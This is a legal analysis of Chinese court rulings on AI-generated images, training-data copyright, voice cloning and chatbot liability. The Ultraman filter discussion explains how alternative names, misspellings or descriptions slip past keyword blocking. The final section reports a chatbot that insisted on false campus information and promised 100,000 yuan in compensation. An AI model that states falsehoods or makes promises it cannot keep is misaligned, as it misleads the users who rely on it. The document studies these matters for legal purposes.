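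Supporters of copyright for AI images can cite the comparison with cameras in Li v. Liu to argue that these images are human creations. Cameras made images far easier to produce, but the law still protects a smartphone photo if the photographer contributed something original. The judges saw image generators as a further step in handing work over to machines. They reasoned that copyright exists to encourage creation, so it should also encourage people who create with the newest tools.

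The comparison is weaker for short prompts, because a photographer chooses a viewpoint and can see roughly what the camera will record, while someone who types a few words cannot foresee the image in the same way. The Huangpu court noted that Midjourney uses its default style to fill in whatever a vague prompt omits. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026) argue in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* that the machine makes the link between a person's creative act and the result less direct. Courts should therefore examine what the machine contributed to find out what the person did.

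Wan and Li also doubt that elaborate instructions make a picture original. Even fifty instructions may fit a thousand different pictures, so they may not explain why this one looks as it does. The reply based on Li v. Liu would be that the user sees each result and responds to it, so the final picture reflects the user's judgments as well as the instructions. This seems the better argument for someone like Wu, but it does not help Chen.

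People also disagree about the incentive argument. Wan and Li think copyright law need only let the AI industry operate normally, and that extra rewards for AI output would discourage people who create by traditional means. Ms Liu's screenshot partly supports them. It shows sellers offering AI pictures by the thousand for a few yuan before any Chinese court had said that such pictures could have copyright, so there was no shortage. But a supply of cheap bulk pictures is little evidence of whether a designer like Lin would spend days on one that competitors could freely copy.

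Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, finds that Chinese courts lean towards protection, and argues that this will distort the incentives to produce new knowledge and shrink the stock of material that everyone may use. Cao would instead protect compilations of AI output that a person has selected and arranged, and let others use them under a statutory licence. The people whose work trained the models would receive compensation. Under this scheme, Lin would have no copyright in the half heart alone but might have it in a book of such pictures, which seems hard on someone who reworked a single image so many times.

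Meanwhile, courts have begun to punish the copying of AI-made works as a crime. *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (Redfearn, 2026) describes a case in which two people screen-recorded more than 1,700 short dramas, made with AI tools that a gaming company had developed, and resold them cheaply online. The defendants argued that the dramas were automated output without copyright. The Huangpu District court in Guangzhou (not the Shanghai court of the same name) disagreed because the makers had supplied original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts. It fined both defendants and sentenced them to eight months in prison, suspended for a year.

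The dramas are an easier case than Li's portrait because a script written by a person can have its own copyright, regardless of how a model is later used with it. For a picture made from prompts alone, a criminal court would have to decide the question that the SPC's drafters could not agree on.

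## Who answers when AI output copies a protected work: the Ultraman cases

An AI service may generate an image of somebody else's character, and the character's owner then has to decide whom to sue. In 2024, courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou each ruled on a claim against a company running such a service. Shanghai Character License Administrative Co (SCLA) brought both claims over Ultraman, a superhero who first appeared on Japanese television in 1966. Tsuburaya Productions owns the copyright, and SCLA has the exclusive licence for China, including the right to sue.

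SCLA asked for 300,000 yuan in each case. It won both, receiving 10,000 yuan in Guangzhou and 30,000 in Hangzhou. The Guangzhou court held that the defendant had itself infringed copyright by producing the pictures. The Hangzhou court held that users had infringed copyright and that the defendant was liable for helping them only because it was at fault.

### Typing "Ultraman"

The Guangzhou defendant ran a website that appears under the pseudonym Tab in the judgment. Tab offered a chatbot and, for paying members, an image generator. In late December 2023, SCLA found that a request for Ultraman produced a picture of him that anyone with access could download. Other requests produced him with long hair and in the style of an illustration. The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024, less than a month after SCLA filed the case, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Awaken, the warrior of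 light*.

To prove copying in China, a claimant must show that the two works are substantially similar and that the defendant had a chance to see the original. Wu Nan (2025), in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*, describes how the judges compared ten of Tab's pictures with one version of the character, Ultraman Tiga. Tiga has a silver body with coloured stripes and a V-shaped chest guard. A line runs down his face from a crystal to his mouth, with an egg-shaped eye on either side.

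Three pictures had all these features, so the court found that Tab had reproduced the character. The other seven kept part of the design but added something new, such as an illustrated style or elements of another cartoon character. The court treated them as adaptations, which also need the owner's permission. It did not rule separately on SCLA's right to put the work online, because its other findings covered the same acts.

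The judges noted that Ultraman is on iQiyi and other large Chinese video sites, and presumed that Tab could have had access to the original unless it proved otherwise. Wu Nan points out that Tab had not trained the model, which belonged to an outside developer, and that the court did not explain whether Tab or the developer needed to have had access. Wu Nan also doubts that a work's presence on the internet is enough to show access when a model produced the picture.

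The presumption seems safe for Ultraman, because a model trained without any pictures of him would probably not produce the crystal, the stripes and the chest guard from his name alone. It would be riskier for a plain character, such as a round yellow face, that two people could easily draw independently.

### What Tab should have done

Tab argued that the developer was responsible for the pictures. The court rejected this under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, administrative rules in force since August 2023. The rules define a provider as anyone who offers such a service to others, including companies that connect to someone else's model to do so, as the law firm King & Wood Mallesons explains in *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*. This definition helps rights holders, who can find the website but may never learn which model it uses.

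After finding infringement, the court considered fault in deciding whether Tab should pay compensation. It held that Tab had failed to take reasonable care because the site had no channel for complaints from rights holders, did not warn users against infringing others' rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated.

None of these steps would have prevented the model from drawing Ultraman. A label may stop people from mistaking a picture for an official one, and a complaint channel helps only once the picture exists. The connection between Tab's failures and SCLA's loss is therefore rather weak. Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, argue that the court shifted the burden of proof on causation to the provider by focusing on the duty of care. In their view, this spared SCLA the problems of evidence that claimants face in Europe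 and the United States. This is a considerable advantage because an outsider can rarely find out how a model produced a particular picture.

The evidence did not establish SCLA's loss or Tab's profit, so the court estimated the damages. It considered Ultraman's fame and the cost of gathering evidence, but also the small number of paying members and the filter Tab introduced after being sued. The court awarded SCLA 10,000 yuan, but SCLA had to pay 1,400 yuan of the court fees, which left it with little compensation.

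The court's more important remedy was an order requiring Tab to take technical measures to stop its service from generating pictures substantially similar to Ultraman. SCLA also asked the court to make Tab delete Ultraman material from its training data, but the judges refused because Tab had not trained the model.

### An add-on trained by users

SCLA filed the Hangzhou case on 20 February 2024, twelve days after winning in Guangzhou. The defendant was Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology Co*, which uses SCLA's Chinese name. Shuimu ran a platform built on open-source image models, where users could train and share small add-ons.

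The add-ons use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Training an image model from scratch takes a vast number of pictures and a lot of computing power. LoRA leaves the base model unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers, often on a few dozen pictures. With these numbers added, the model tends to produce whatever those pictures have in common. Li's portrait of a woman at dusk used a LoRA add-on for the traditional Chinese dress.

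On Shuimu's platform, a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted some settings and trained an Ultraman add-on. The user could then publish the add-on, with a sample picture as its cover. Other users combined the add-on with a base model, typed a prompt and got new pictures of Ultraman, which they could download or share. The platform displayed these pictures and add-ons on its home page and under "Recommendations" and "IP Works". It sold memberships and points, and rewarded users who published models.

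SCLA wanted Shuimu to stop letting users train and publish Ultraman models, delete everything related to them, and block the character's name across the platform. It also claimed unfair competition. Shuimu relied on the notice-and-takedown rule, under which a company that hosts other people's material becomes liable if it fails to act in time after proper notice of an infringement. It argued that users had uploaded all the Ultraman pictures and that its tools had many lawful uses.

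The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* summarises the reasoning from the court's announcement. The judges agreed that Shuimu did not necessarily have to check every picture before users trained on it or published the results. But a platform can't wait for a notice before acting if it should already know about an infringement, and the judges thought Shuimu should have known.

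The judges relied mainly on the home page, where the add-ons' covers plainly showed Ultraman, a famous character. They also reasoned that, although a provider usually can't foresee what a general model will draw, Shuimu should have foreseen that copies would spread, because the Ultraman add-on reliably produced the character and any user could reuse it.

The court held Shuimu to a higher standard of care than the original makers of the open-source models, because Shuimu had adapted those models for particular uses and earned money from the people who used them. Yet Shuimu stated in its terms of service that it would not review user uploads. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the evidence also did not clearly show a complaint channel in an obvious place. After SCLA sued, Shuimu blocked some of the material and began checking for infringements, which convinced the judges that it could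 have done so earlier.

Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that the court ordered Shuimu to delete the Ultraman pictures and add-ons, stop offering the add-ons, and take effective measures against further infringement. The court refused to make Shuimu delete everything that users had uploaded. The judges were more lenient about training on protected works than about the output.

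SCLA appealed because the trial court had not found unfair competition, and pointed to 18 pictures and models that looked something like Ultraman. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal on 30 December 2024. It held that the complaint still rested on copyright in the character, and that competition law should not be used to judge the same conduct again. It also found that Shuimu had not aimed its training service at Ultraman, since the platform produced Ultraman models only when users supplied Ultraman material.

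On the competition claim, the appeal judges gave Shuimu credit for the measures it took after SCLA sued, although the same measures had counted against it in the copyright claim. The two views are compatible because the copyright claim depended on whether Shuimu could have acted sooner, while the competition claim depended on whether it ran its business dishonestly.

### Who made the copy?

Tab's service supplied the character when users provided its name. Shuimu's users supplied the pictures, trained the add-on and published it, and the court saw no evidence that Shuimu had acted jointly with them. This difference seems to be the main reason Tab infringed directly while Shuimu only contributed to infringement.

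Technical control over the model explains the difference less well. Tab had not trained the model and passed its users' requests to an outside developer, whereas Shuimu had modified and deployed its models itself. If technical control had been decisive, Shuimu would more likely have been the direct infringer. The control that mattered in Hangzhou was over the platform, because Shuimu could see what its home page was promoting and take it down.

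The rights that SCLA relied on also made a difference. In Hangzhou it relied on its right to put the character online, and users had posted the pictures. The Guangzhou findings concerned reproduction and adaptation, which happened as soon as Tab's service generated a picture. SCLA could have argued in Hangzhou that the platform also made a copy each time it generated Ultraman, which would have been harder for Shuimu to answer.

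Under the Guangzhou court's reasoning, better precautions might have spared Tab from paying damages but not from the order to stop. Shuimu could have avoided liability altogether by taking such precautions, under the Hangzhou court's reasoning. Companies would therefore much rather be in Shuimu's position, even though Shuimu paid three times as much as Tab.

Ma and colleagues see a consensus among Chinese courts that an AI platform does not infringe directly when users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the results. That describes the Hangzhou case but not the Guangzhou one, where users uploaded nothing. Most people who use an image generator only type a request, as Tab's members did, so the stricter Guangzhou ruling may apply to the more common situation. The SPC did not issue guidance until Article 12 of the September 2026 Opinions.

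### A platform that did enough

A later case shows what a platform can do to avoid liability. On 3 November 2025, the Jinshan District court in Shanghai ruled on an add-on for generating images of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user had trained it on pictures of her with a platform's LoRA feature and published it for others to use. The court held that the user had directly infringed copyright and ordered him to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025).

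The court cleared the platform. According to HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the platform had given users notices, set up complaint and review procedures, removed infringing models promptly, updated its screening, and forwarded the claimant's notices. Shuimu offered much the same training feature but had told users it would review nothing. Precautions therefore seem to explain most of the difference between the two results. It is hard to judge how much Medusa's lesser fame contributed because, according to Ma and colleagues, the judgment has not been made public.

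The Jinshan court also disagreed with the Guangzhou court about adaptation. It held that the user had not adapted Medusa, because he had put too little creative effort into the add-on and the pictures for them to count as new works. The Guangzhou court had found adaptation in pictures generated from a few plain words. Under the Jinshan standard, SCLA would probably have lost that part of its claim, though it could still have argued that the altered pictures reproduced parts of Ultraman.

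### Stolen illustrations on jigsaw puzzles

Users who copy for profit can also go to prison. On 22 April 2026, the Beijing High Court publicised a criminal case among its model cases for 2025. The law firm Merits & Tree summarises it in its *人工智能月刊* (2026). Between March and July 2024, a man named Yao had others use Stable Diffusion and similar open-source software to generate pictures based on other people's illustrations. A man named Luo arranged for an e-commerce company to print the generated pictures on jigsaw puzzles, which Yao and two partners sold online. They sold more than 3,000 puzzles for over 270,000 yuan. Zhang, an illustrator whose work they had copied, found out in May 2024 and went to the police.

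*Beijing court hands AI copyright violators up to 18 months in prison* (Cao, 2025) identifies the court as the Tongzhou District court, which convicted the company and all four people. Yao and Luo each received 18 months in prison and a fine of 60,000 yuan. The two partners received suspended sentences and fines of 25,000 yuan each. The company had to pay 100,000 yuan, and nobody appealed. Luo had already paid Zhang 150,000 yuan in compensation, fifteen times what SCLA received from Tab.

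The copying was easier to prove than in the Ultraman cases. The court did not need to presume that the defendants had seen the illustrations, because the defendants had put them into the software themselves. The sellers used a "picture-to-picture" method, in which the generator starts from an existing image and varies it. Barry Sookman's *AI visual effects and copyright infringement* (2025) therefore attributes the infringement to the copying of the original artworks, which the software then changed only slightly.

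### Can a filter keep Ultraman out?

The main objection to making providers responsible for output is that they can't reliably prevent a model from drawing a character. For example, after SCLA sued, Tab blocked "Ultraman" and any phrase containing it, but SCLA then showed that a request for "Tiga" still produced the character.

A keyword filter checks only the words of the request and leaves the model unchanged. Users can get around it with another name, a misspelling, or a description of a silver hero with a light on his chest. The provider can keep adding words but will never think of them all, and blocking "silver hero" would also block many lawful pictures. Retraining might weaken the model's ability to draw Ultraman, but Tab was using someone else's model. The NYS Science & Technology Law Center asks how much filtering a court can require and what should trigger the duty to filter, questions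 that American courts have also faced with YouTube.

The Guangzhou court ordered Tab to ensure that requests related to Ultraman no longer produce pictures substantially similar to him, but left the method to Tab. Taken literally, the order is strict, because one more "Tiga" picture would breach it. However, it does not cover a picture that happens to resemble Ultraman after an unrelated request. The judges reduced the damages because the filter had worked to some extent. They said that providers should take "reasonable and affordable precautions" and that overburdening a young industry would be unwise.

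IP Helpdesk's *China's Top Ten Copyright Cases and Events 2024* (2025) gives keyword filtering as an example of what providers should do after an infringement. Given what happened at the trial, a provider would be rash to rely on filtering alone. It could also compare each generated image with known images of Ultraman before showing it to the user. This would catch many copies however the user worded the request, but it would cost more and still miss some.

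Shuimu had an easier task because it could delete the Ultraman add-ons instead of trying to guess every possible prompt. The Hangzhou court judged Shuimu's precautions by the technology available at the time of the infringement, so courts may expect more as filters improve. They do not seem to expect perfection, since the Jinshan court cleared a platform that had taken precautions even though the Medusa add-on still appeared on it.

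These rulings answer the objection fairly well on damages, because a provider can avoid or reduce them by making a reasonable effort. The objection is stronger against the order to stop. If Tab had improved its filter as far as it could and a user had still obtained Ultraman with a new phrase, it is unclear whether Tab would have breached the order or had to shut down its image generator to comply.

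## Training a model on other people's works

The owners of Ultraman and Medusa could each show a court a picture that copied their character. An illustrator whose drawings were used to train a model may have no such picture, because the model may produce new images in roughly her style without copying any one drawing, and copyright does not protect a style. She then has to argue that the training itself infringed her rights. The lawyers Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026) reviewed the Chinese rulings in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* on 26 November and concluded that it is not clear from the existing cases how courts would treat a developer that gathers works and trains on them itself.

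### Which steps make a copy

Suppose a company wants to train an image generator on a million illustrations from the web. It downloads them to its servers, removes duplicates and broken files, resizes the rest and attaches a description to each. During training, the servers load the pictures in small batches. In a common method, software adds random noise to each picture, the model predicts the noise, and the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the next prediction. After many rounds, the company has a large file of numbers that works without the illustrations. It can then delete the illustrations, though it may want to keep them for training the next version.

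These steps mainly concern the reproduction right, the owner's exclusive right to make copies. Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, think courts may well find that loading, analysing and storing works on a server infringes this right. Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi (2026), in *AI训练能否直接使用公开互联网数据*, see a risk in cleaning and labelling the works too. Downloading is the clearest case, because a saved illustration is a complete copy that anyone with access can open. The finished model is the least clear case, because it contains no picture files but can sometimes produce a close likeness of a picture it was trained on.

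The right to put a work online matters only if the company publishes the dataset or the model's copies. A company that keeps its dataset private therefore mainly risks infringing the right of reproduction.

Judges in Shanghai have disagreed about the training step. The user in the Medusa case trained two add-ons on more than twenty screenshots of Medusa that he took from the series. According to HLC, the trial court found that he had copied her when he extracted the pictures and when he trained, published and used the add-ons. On 29 April 2026, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the finding against the user on appeal and cleared the platform, as reported in MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026), but it changed the reasoning.

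The appeal judges described the reproduction right as essentially a right to control whether a work appears again. In their view, training infringed this right only once a user's request led the add-on to produce a picture substantially similar to the originals, because only then could other people see the work. Cai and Qiu explain that the judges regarded the add-on as a statistical compression of the pictures, which may not be able to reproduce them.

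The ruling helps developers, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the judges also said that the right covers fixing a work in a new copy that can show it again, directly or indirectly. A saved screenshot fits that description, since anyone who opens the file sees Medusa. A folder of a million downloaded illustrations fits it too, so the dataset may be a copy even if the trained model is not. A company could reply that nobody outside can see its folder, but taken literally, that argument would let anyone copy a whole library if they kept it private.

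### A closed list of exceptions

If training does copy works, the developer needs permission or an exception. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the exceptions, which include private study and quotation. An exception applies only if the use is of a kind that the law lists, does not interfere with the normal use of the work, and does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

Cai and Qiu argue that training fails the first condition because neither the list nor any other law or administrative regulation permits it. On this reading, a court would not need to ask whether the training hurt anyone. They add that training on works from an unlawful source, such as a pirate site, infringes copyright regardless of the test.

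American law is more flexible because its fair use rule has no closed list of permitted uses. A court can excuse a new kind of use after weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. The SPC came close to this approach in a 2011 policy document on culture and the economy. It told courts they could weigh much the same four factors and find a use reasonable where technical innovation and commercial development truly required it.

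Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the 2011 text. Some see an American-style rule in it. Others point out that the same passage requires courts to apply the statutory exceptions properly, so the factors can only help a judge decide whether a use falls within one of those exceptions. The narrower reading seems safer because the text is only a set of Opinions, which can hardly add an exception that the statute omits.

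Beijing courts used the factors in a writer's suit over Google's book-scanning project. They held that Google had infringed copyright by scanning the writer's whole book, although readers could see only short extracts. A developer that copies whole works into a private dataset seems to be in a similar position, even if the public never sees the copies.

Article 7 of the Interim Measures, the administrative rules on generative AI, requires providers to train on data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property rights. It doesn't specify whether unlicensed training infringes those rights, so the answer still depends on the Copyright Law. Zhu and Lü warn companies not to assume they may train on anything they can access, because an author who posts an article online has not given up the rights in it.

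The Hangzhou Internet Court has gone furthest in the developers' favour. In the Ultraman case, it explained why it would not order Shuimu to delete everything that users had uploaded. It reasoned that generative AI generally uses earlier works to analyse their ideas, language and style and to extract patterns for new creations, and that training keeps the works only temporarily and does not show them to the public. The court said such training could count as fair use unless there was evidence that it was meant to use a work's original expression, impaired the work's normal use or unreasonably harmed the owner.

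These remarks fit the facts poorly. A user who trains an add-on on pictures of Ultraman wants only Ultraman's original expression, so the exception the court described does not seem to cover him. The remarks make more sense for a general model trained on millions of pictures, some of them of Ultraman, but no such model's training was in dispute. The judges also relied on an exception that Article 24 does not list. The appeal court expressly declined to comment on the point because SCLA had appealed only on other grounds.

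### Four illustrators against Trik

The illustrators' suit raises the question more directly. Four illustrators had published their work on Xiaohongshu, the platform where Li posted his portrait. They thought that some pictures made by Trik, an image generator associated with Xiaohongshu, looked too much like theirs. They sued the companies behind Xiaohongshu and Trik in the Beijing Internet Court, claiming that the companies had trained Trik on their works without permission. The court heard the case in June 2024.

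No judgment seems to have come out by late November 2026, more than two years later. A judgment would have helped answer the question that Cai and Qiu describe as open.

The illustrators have to prove that their works were in the training data, which outsiders can't inspect. A picture with the same face, pose and brushwork as one of their drawings would be strong evidence. A picture in a similar style is much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the style from other artists or imitators. The September 2026 Opinions may help, since under them a developer that denies infringement is expected to account for its training data.

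Under the Shanghai court's reasoning in the Medusa appeal, the illustrators might lose even with that proof. If Trik had learned from their drawings but produced only new pictures in a similar style, the training would not have infringed the reproduction right. They would then have no remedy against a cheap tool that can work in their style, which is probably what worries them most. The Beijing court does not have to follow the Shanghai ruling and could treat the stored drawings as copies.

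The outcome could also depend on a contract. Large internet platforms commonly include a clause in their user agreements that lets them train AI on users' data, the copyright scholar Li Zonghui told Shanghai Securities News in *训练数据来源是判定AI侵权重要标尺* (2026). If an illustrator had accepted a valid clause of that kind, the company would have had permission and would not need an exception. A court would have to decide whether general wording about improving the service covers a commercial image generator, and whether the clause is fair to the user. The clause could not give the company permission to use drawings that somebody else had reposted, because that person had no rights to grant.

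### iQiyi against MiniMax

The video platform iQiyi is in a stronger position. It sued MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up that builds large AI models, in the city's Xuhui District court. According to Pandaily's *iQIYI Sues Minimax for Unauthorized Use of Content in Model Training*, iQiyi claimed that MiniMax had trained on its material without permission and that the resulting content infringed its copyright. It asked the court to order MiniMax to stop and to award about 100,000 yuan. MLex's *iQIYI sues Chinese AI startup MiniMax for copyright infringement in landmark case* (2025) reports that the court had heard the case by the start of 2025. As with Trik, no judgment appears to have been published by late November 2026.

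The sum is trivial for companies of this size, so iQiyi presumably cares more about the order to stop, which could be expensive for MiniMax. Unlike Tab, MiniMax builds its own models, so a court could order it to delete training data. Deleting a show from the dataset would not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. If the court wanted that removed too, MiniMax might have to retrain the model without the show. A judge who found infringement might well prefer to order filters and damages.

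The claim about output gives iQiyi a way to win that the illustrators may not have. An appeal would probably go to the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court, which decided the Medusa appeal. If iQiyi can prove that MiniMax's model reproduces scenes or characters from iQiyi's shows, it could win there without persuading the court that training alone is copying. The Xuhui court could also rule on the output without addressing the training, as the Guangzhou court did with Ultraman.

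MiniMax faces the same two claims in the United States. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued over its Hailuo video service, and a federal court refused to dismiss the case, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The court found that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement both in the training and in "near perfect likenesses" of their characters. At that stage, the court decides only whether the claims could succeed if the facts are as the studios describe them. A final win for the studios would not bind a Chinese judge, who has a closed list to apply, but it would put pressure on MiniMax to license the films it trains on or leave them out.

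### Learning or copying?

The drafters of the September 2026 Opinions considered a rule on training but left it out because opinion was too divided. Their commentary, which An summarises, gives arguments for each side.

Supporters of training want courts either to treat it as fair use, as the Hangzhou remarks do, or to find that it doesn't infringe at all, which the Medusa appeal comes close to doing. They compare training to the way people learn, and argue that it doesn't impair the normal use of works and usually doesn't reproduce them. They also argue that a model needs vast numbers of works whose owners are widely scattered, so asking each owner for permission would cost too much and hold back AI.

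The comparison with learning works reasonably well for what a model takes from a picture. An art student who studies the illustrators' posts and then paints in their style infringes nothing, and it is not obvious why software that does the same should infringe. The comparison works less well for how the model is trained, because the developer typically stores complete copies of the pictures, while the student can look at them on Xiaohongshu without saving them all. A model can also produce thousands of pictures a day, far more than a student could.

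Whether training impairs the normal use of a work depends on which uses count as normal. Training a model on iQiyi's shows does not make subscribers cancel. But owners have begun to sell permission to train, and if that is now a normal way to earn money from a film, training without paying interferes with it. This argument is partly circular, because an owner can charge for permission only if the law requires permission, and the statute provides no way for a judge to resolve the circularity.

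The argument about cost is weaker in these two cases than in general. It is persuasive when a developer trains on billions of web pages by people it cannot identify. But MiniMax could have approached iQiyi, a single company with a large catalogue, and Xiaohongshu could have messaged the individual illustrators, who each already had an account with it. A court could accept that licensing the whole internet is impossible and still expect a developer to ask the owners it can easily find.

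Opponents reply that models can reproduce the works in their training data or produce content that competes with them. The Medusa add-on did reproduce its sources, and iQiyi says MiniMax's model did too. These are good reasons to hold somebody responsible for the output, but they don't show that training is unlawful when the output copies nothing, especially if the developer filters out copies.

The illustrators' more serious complaint is competition. A client who would have commissioned one of them might use Trik instead, even if its picture copied nothing. But the client could also have hired a cheaper artist with a similar style, and copyright has never protected illustrators from that. Opponents would have to persuade a court that competition from a machine is an unreasonable harm when the same competition from a person is not. The scale of machine competition may be a good enough reason,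 but a ruling on that basis would be new in Chinese law.

Opponents also want to avoid a single rule for all training, since training varies and some of it is not commercial. This seems right, because a university that trains a model to date old paintings has little in common with a user who trains an add-on on twenty pictures of Medusa to sell it. Trik and MiniMax's model fall somewhere in between, since they are commercial but general. The same argument counts equally against a blanket ban and a blanket exception.

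The opponents' last argument, that the statute leaves no room for training, is the hardest to answer. A judge who wants to excuse training can go beyond the statute's list of exceptions, as the Hangzhou judges did, or define copying so narrowly that no exception is needed, as the Shanghai judges did. The Shanghai approach is more faithful to the statute, but it is hard to apply to the stored dataset. Under current law, opponents seem to have the better argument against developers that download and keep complete works, though supporters have a decent argument for changing the law.

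### Licences, opt-outs and payment

Some proposals would let developers get permission without negotiating separately for every work. Li Zonghui suggested in November 2026 that developers sign contracts with the collective management organisations for writing, music and audiovisual works, which could license their members' works in bulk. Li also pointed to a marketplace that Microsoft launched in February 2026, where publishers set out their terms and AI companies buy permission. Publishers get reports on how much the buyers use their content, which helps them set prices.

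Li thinks this suits specialised models best, because they need high-quality material from one field, and a few owners often hold much of it. It would suit a dispute like iQiyi's, but it would help less with illustrators who belong to no organisation, and it would not help with works whose owners can't be traced.

Another of Li's suggestions is open licences such as Creative Commons, under which owners allow certain uses in advance. These licences are free to use and their terms are clear, but some forbid commercial use, and people who make a living from their pictures have little reason to offer them. Li would also let platforms pay users for their data with discounts or extra features, if users know what they are agreeing to and can refuse. Such an offer from Xiaohongshu to the illustrators might have prevented the lawsuit, though a discount is worth little to professionals who lose commissions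 to the tool.

By contrast, Zhu and Lü describe how the European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. An opt-out like this would solve the problem of untraceable owners, since silence would count as consent. But the illustrators would have to reserve their rights before a developer collected their drawings, and they could do little about copies that fans had reposted.

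A statutory licence would let developers train on works without permission if they paid a fee set by law. Cao Bo's scheme for AI output also includes compensation for the people whose works trained the models. Cai and Qiu do not decide whether training should come under a statutory licence or fair use, and think legislators and courts need to study the question further.

Payment may be a disappointing compromise because each creator could receive very little. If developers paid 100 million yuan a year for a billion pictures, each picture would earn a tenth of a yuan. An illustrator with 500 drawings in the dataset would receive 50 yuan a year, and finding and paying her could easily cost more. Paying more for works that influence the output more would be fairer, but measuring how much one drawing contributed to a model is very hard. A fund that supports illustrators as a group would be cheaper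 to run, but it would not pay them for the use of their own work.

The SPC can't create an opt-out or a statutory licence on its own. *技术不是“免责牌”* (People's Court Daily, 2026) reports that its drafters plan to guide lower courts on training through reference cases and the Court Answers Platform until they have more experience. A judgment on Trik or MiniMax would be an obvious candidate for a reference case. The State Council, however, could add an exception for training when it revises the regulations implementing the Copyright Law, without waiting for the legislature to amend the law, because Article 24 recognises exceptions provided by administrative regulations.

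## Cloned voices and false statements by chatbots

The illustrators suing over Trik have no exclusive right to their style, but a voice artist has a stronger legal position because the Civil Code protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court applied that protection to a voice made by software. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes the case as China's first of its kind.

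### One recording and five companies

Yin, a voice actor, found that works using Yin's voice had spread across several well-known apps. Yin traced the voice to a text-to-speech product, which reads aloud whatever a customer types.

According to the Beijing Internet Court's September 2025 summary, a media company had hired Yin to make recordings and owned the copyright in them. It supplied the audio to a software company under a data agreement. The software company built the product from only one of the recordings and sold it on another firm's cloud platform. A reseller ordered it for the company whose platform Yin had traced, and that company connected it to its own service without altering the voice. Yin sued all five companies.

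The judges had to decide whether a synthetic voice could count as Yin's. They reasoned that a human voice is distinctive and stable enough for people who hear it repeatedly to recognise the speaker. The law also protects a synthetic version if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with the speaker by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. Including people in the field helps someone like Yin, since many listeners who know a voice from a film could not name the actor.

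Yin met the test fairly easily. The software company had used only Yin's voice, and when the judges compared the product with Yin's voice in court, the two sounded very similar.

If the company had mixed Yin's recording with those of twenty other actors, perhaps nobody could have recognised any of them, and a claim over the voice would have been harder to win. Another ruling by the same court suggests that the actors could try claiming infringement of their rights in personal information instead. In that case, a company had taken a blogger's videos, replaced the face, and offered them to paying users as templates for a face-swapping app. The court found no infringement of the blogger's likeness, because viewers would now identify someone else. But it found that the company had infringed the blogger's rights in personal information by collecting and analysing the blogger's face without consent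 in order to replace it.

The media company and the software company said they had permission. The court agreed that the media company had rights in the recordings, but held that these did not include a right to let others use AI on Yin's voice. An actor agrees to read the particular words in a recording, but a synthetic voice can be used to read an advertisement the actor would have refused, or to replace the actor in later jobs. If owning a recording were enough, anyone who had paid Yin to make one could have sold a substitute for Yin. The court objected that Yin had not given informed consent, so a contract that clearly covered cloning would probably have been valid, but a general clause assigning all rights in the recordings probably would not have been.

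The court ordered the media company and the software company to compensate Yin for economic loss. It estimated the amount from the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and the number of plays. The other three companies owed no damages because they were not at fault, but one of them, the company whose platform Yin had traced, had to apologise in writing, as did the software company. The media company did not have to apologise, apparently because Yin had not asked it to.

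This division seems fair because the software company knew its product came from one actor and could have contacted Yin, while the later buyers saw only a voice for sale on a cloud platform.

In another case, a promoter advertised a bookseller's parenting books with footage of a well-known speaker on education and a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice. The bookseller had commissioned the promotion, could review the videos under the platform's rules, and profited from them. The court held it jointly liable with the promoter because it should have checked whether the speaker had agreed.

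Nobody appealed in Yin's case, and the SPC later included it among its model cases for the fifth anniversary of the Civil Code.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

Fault is harder to establish when a chatbot states falsehoods, because no company intends that, whereas the software company meant to copy a voice. Engineers call these plausible but untrue statements "hallucinations".

On 29 June 2025, Liang asked a chatbot about a vocational college in Yunnan, and it gave him false information about a campus. 环球网's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元* identifies him as the brother of a university entrance candidate. When Liang called the chatbot a liar, it repeated that the campus existed and replied, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," in City News Service's translation. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and acknowledged its mistake only after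 he showed it the college's official admissions information.

Liang sued there on 25 July, 浙江法治报 (2026) reports. He asked the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the false information had misled him and that the company owed him the promised compensation. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025.

*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) gives the court's reasons for rejecting the promise. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a binding promise of its own or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to communicate an offer, and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise, given general attitudes and business practice.

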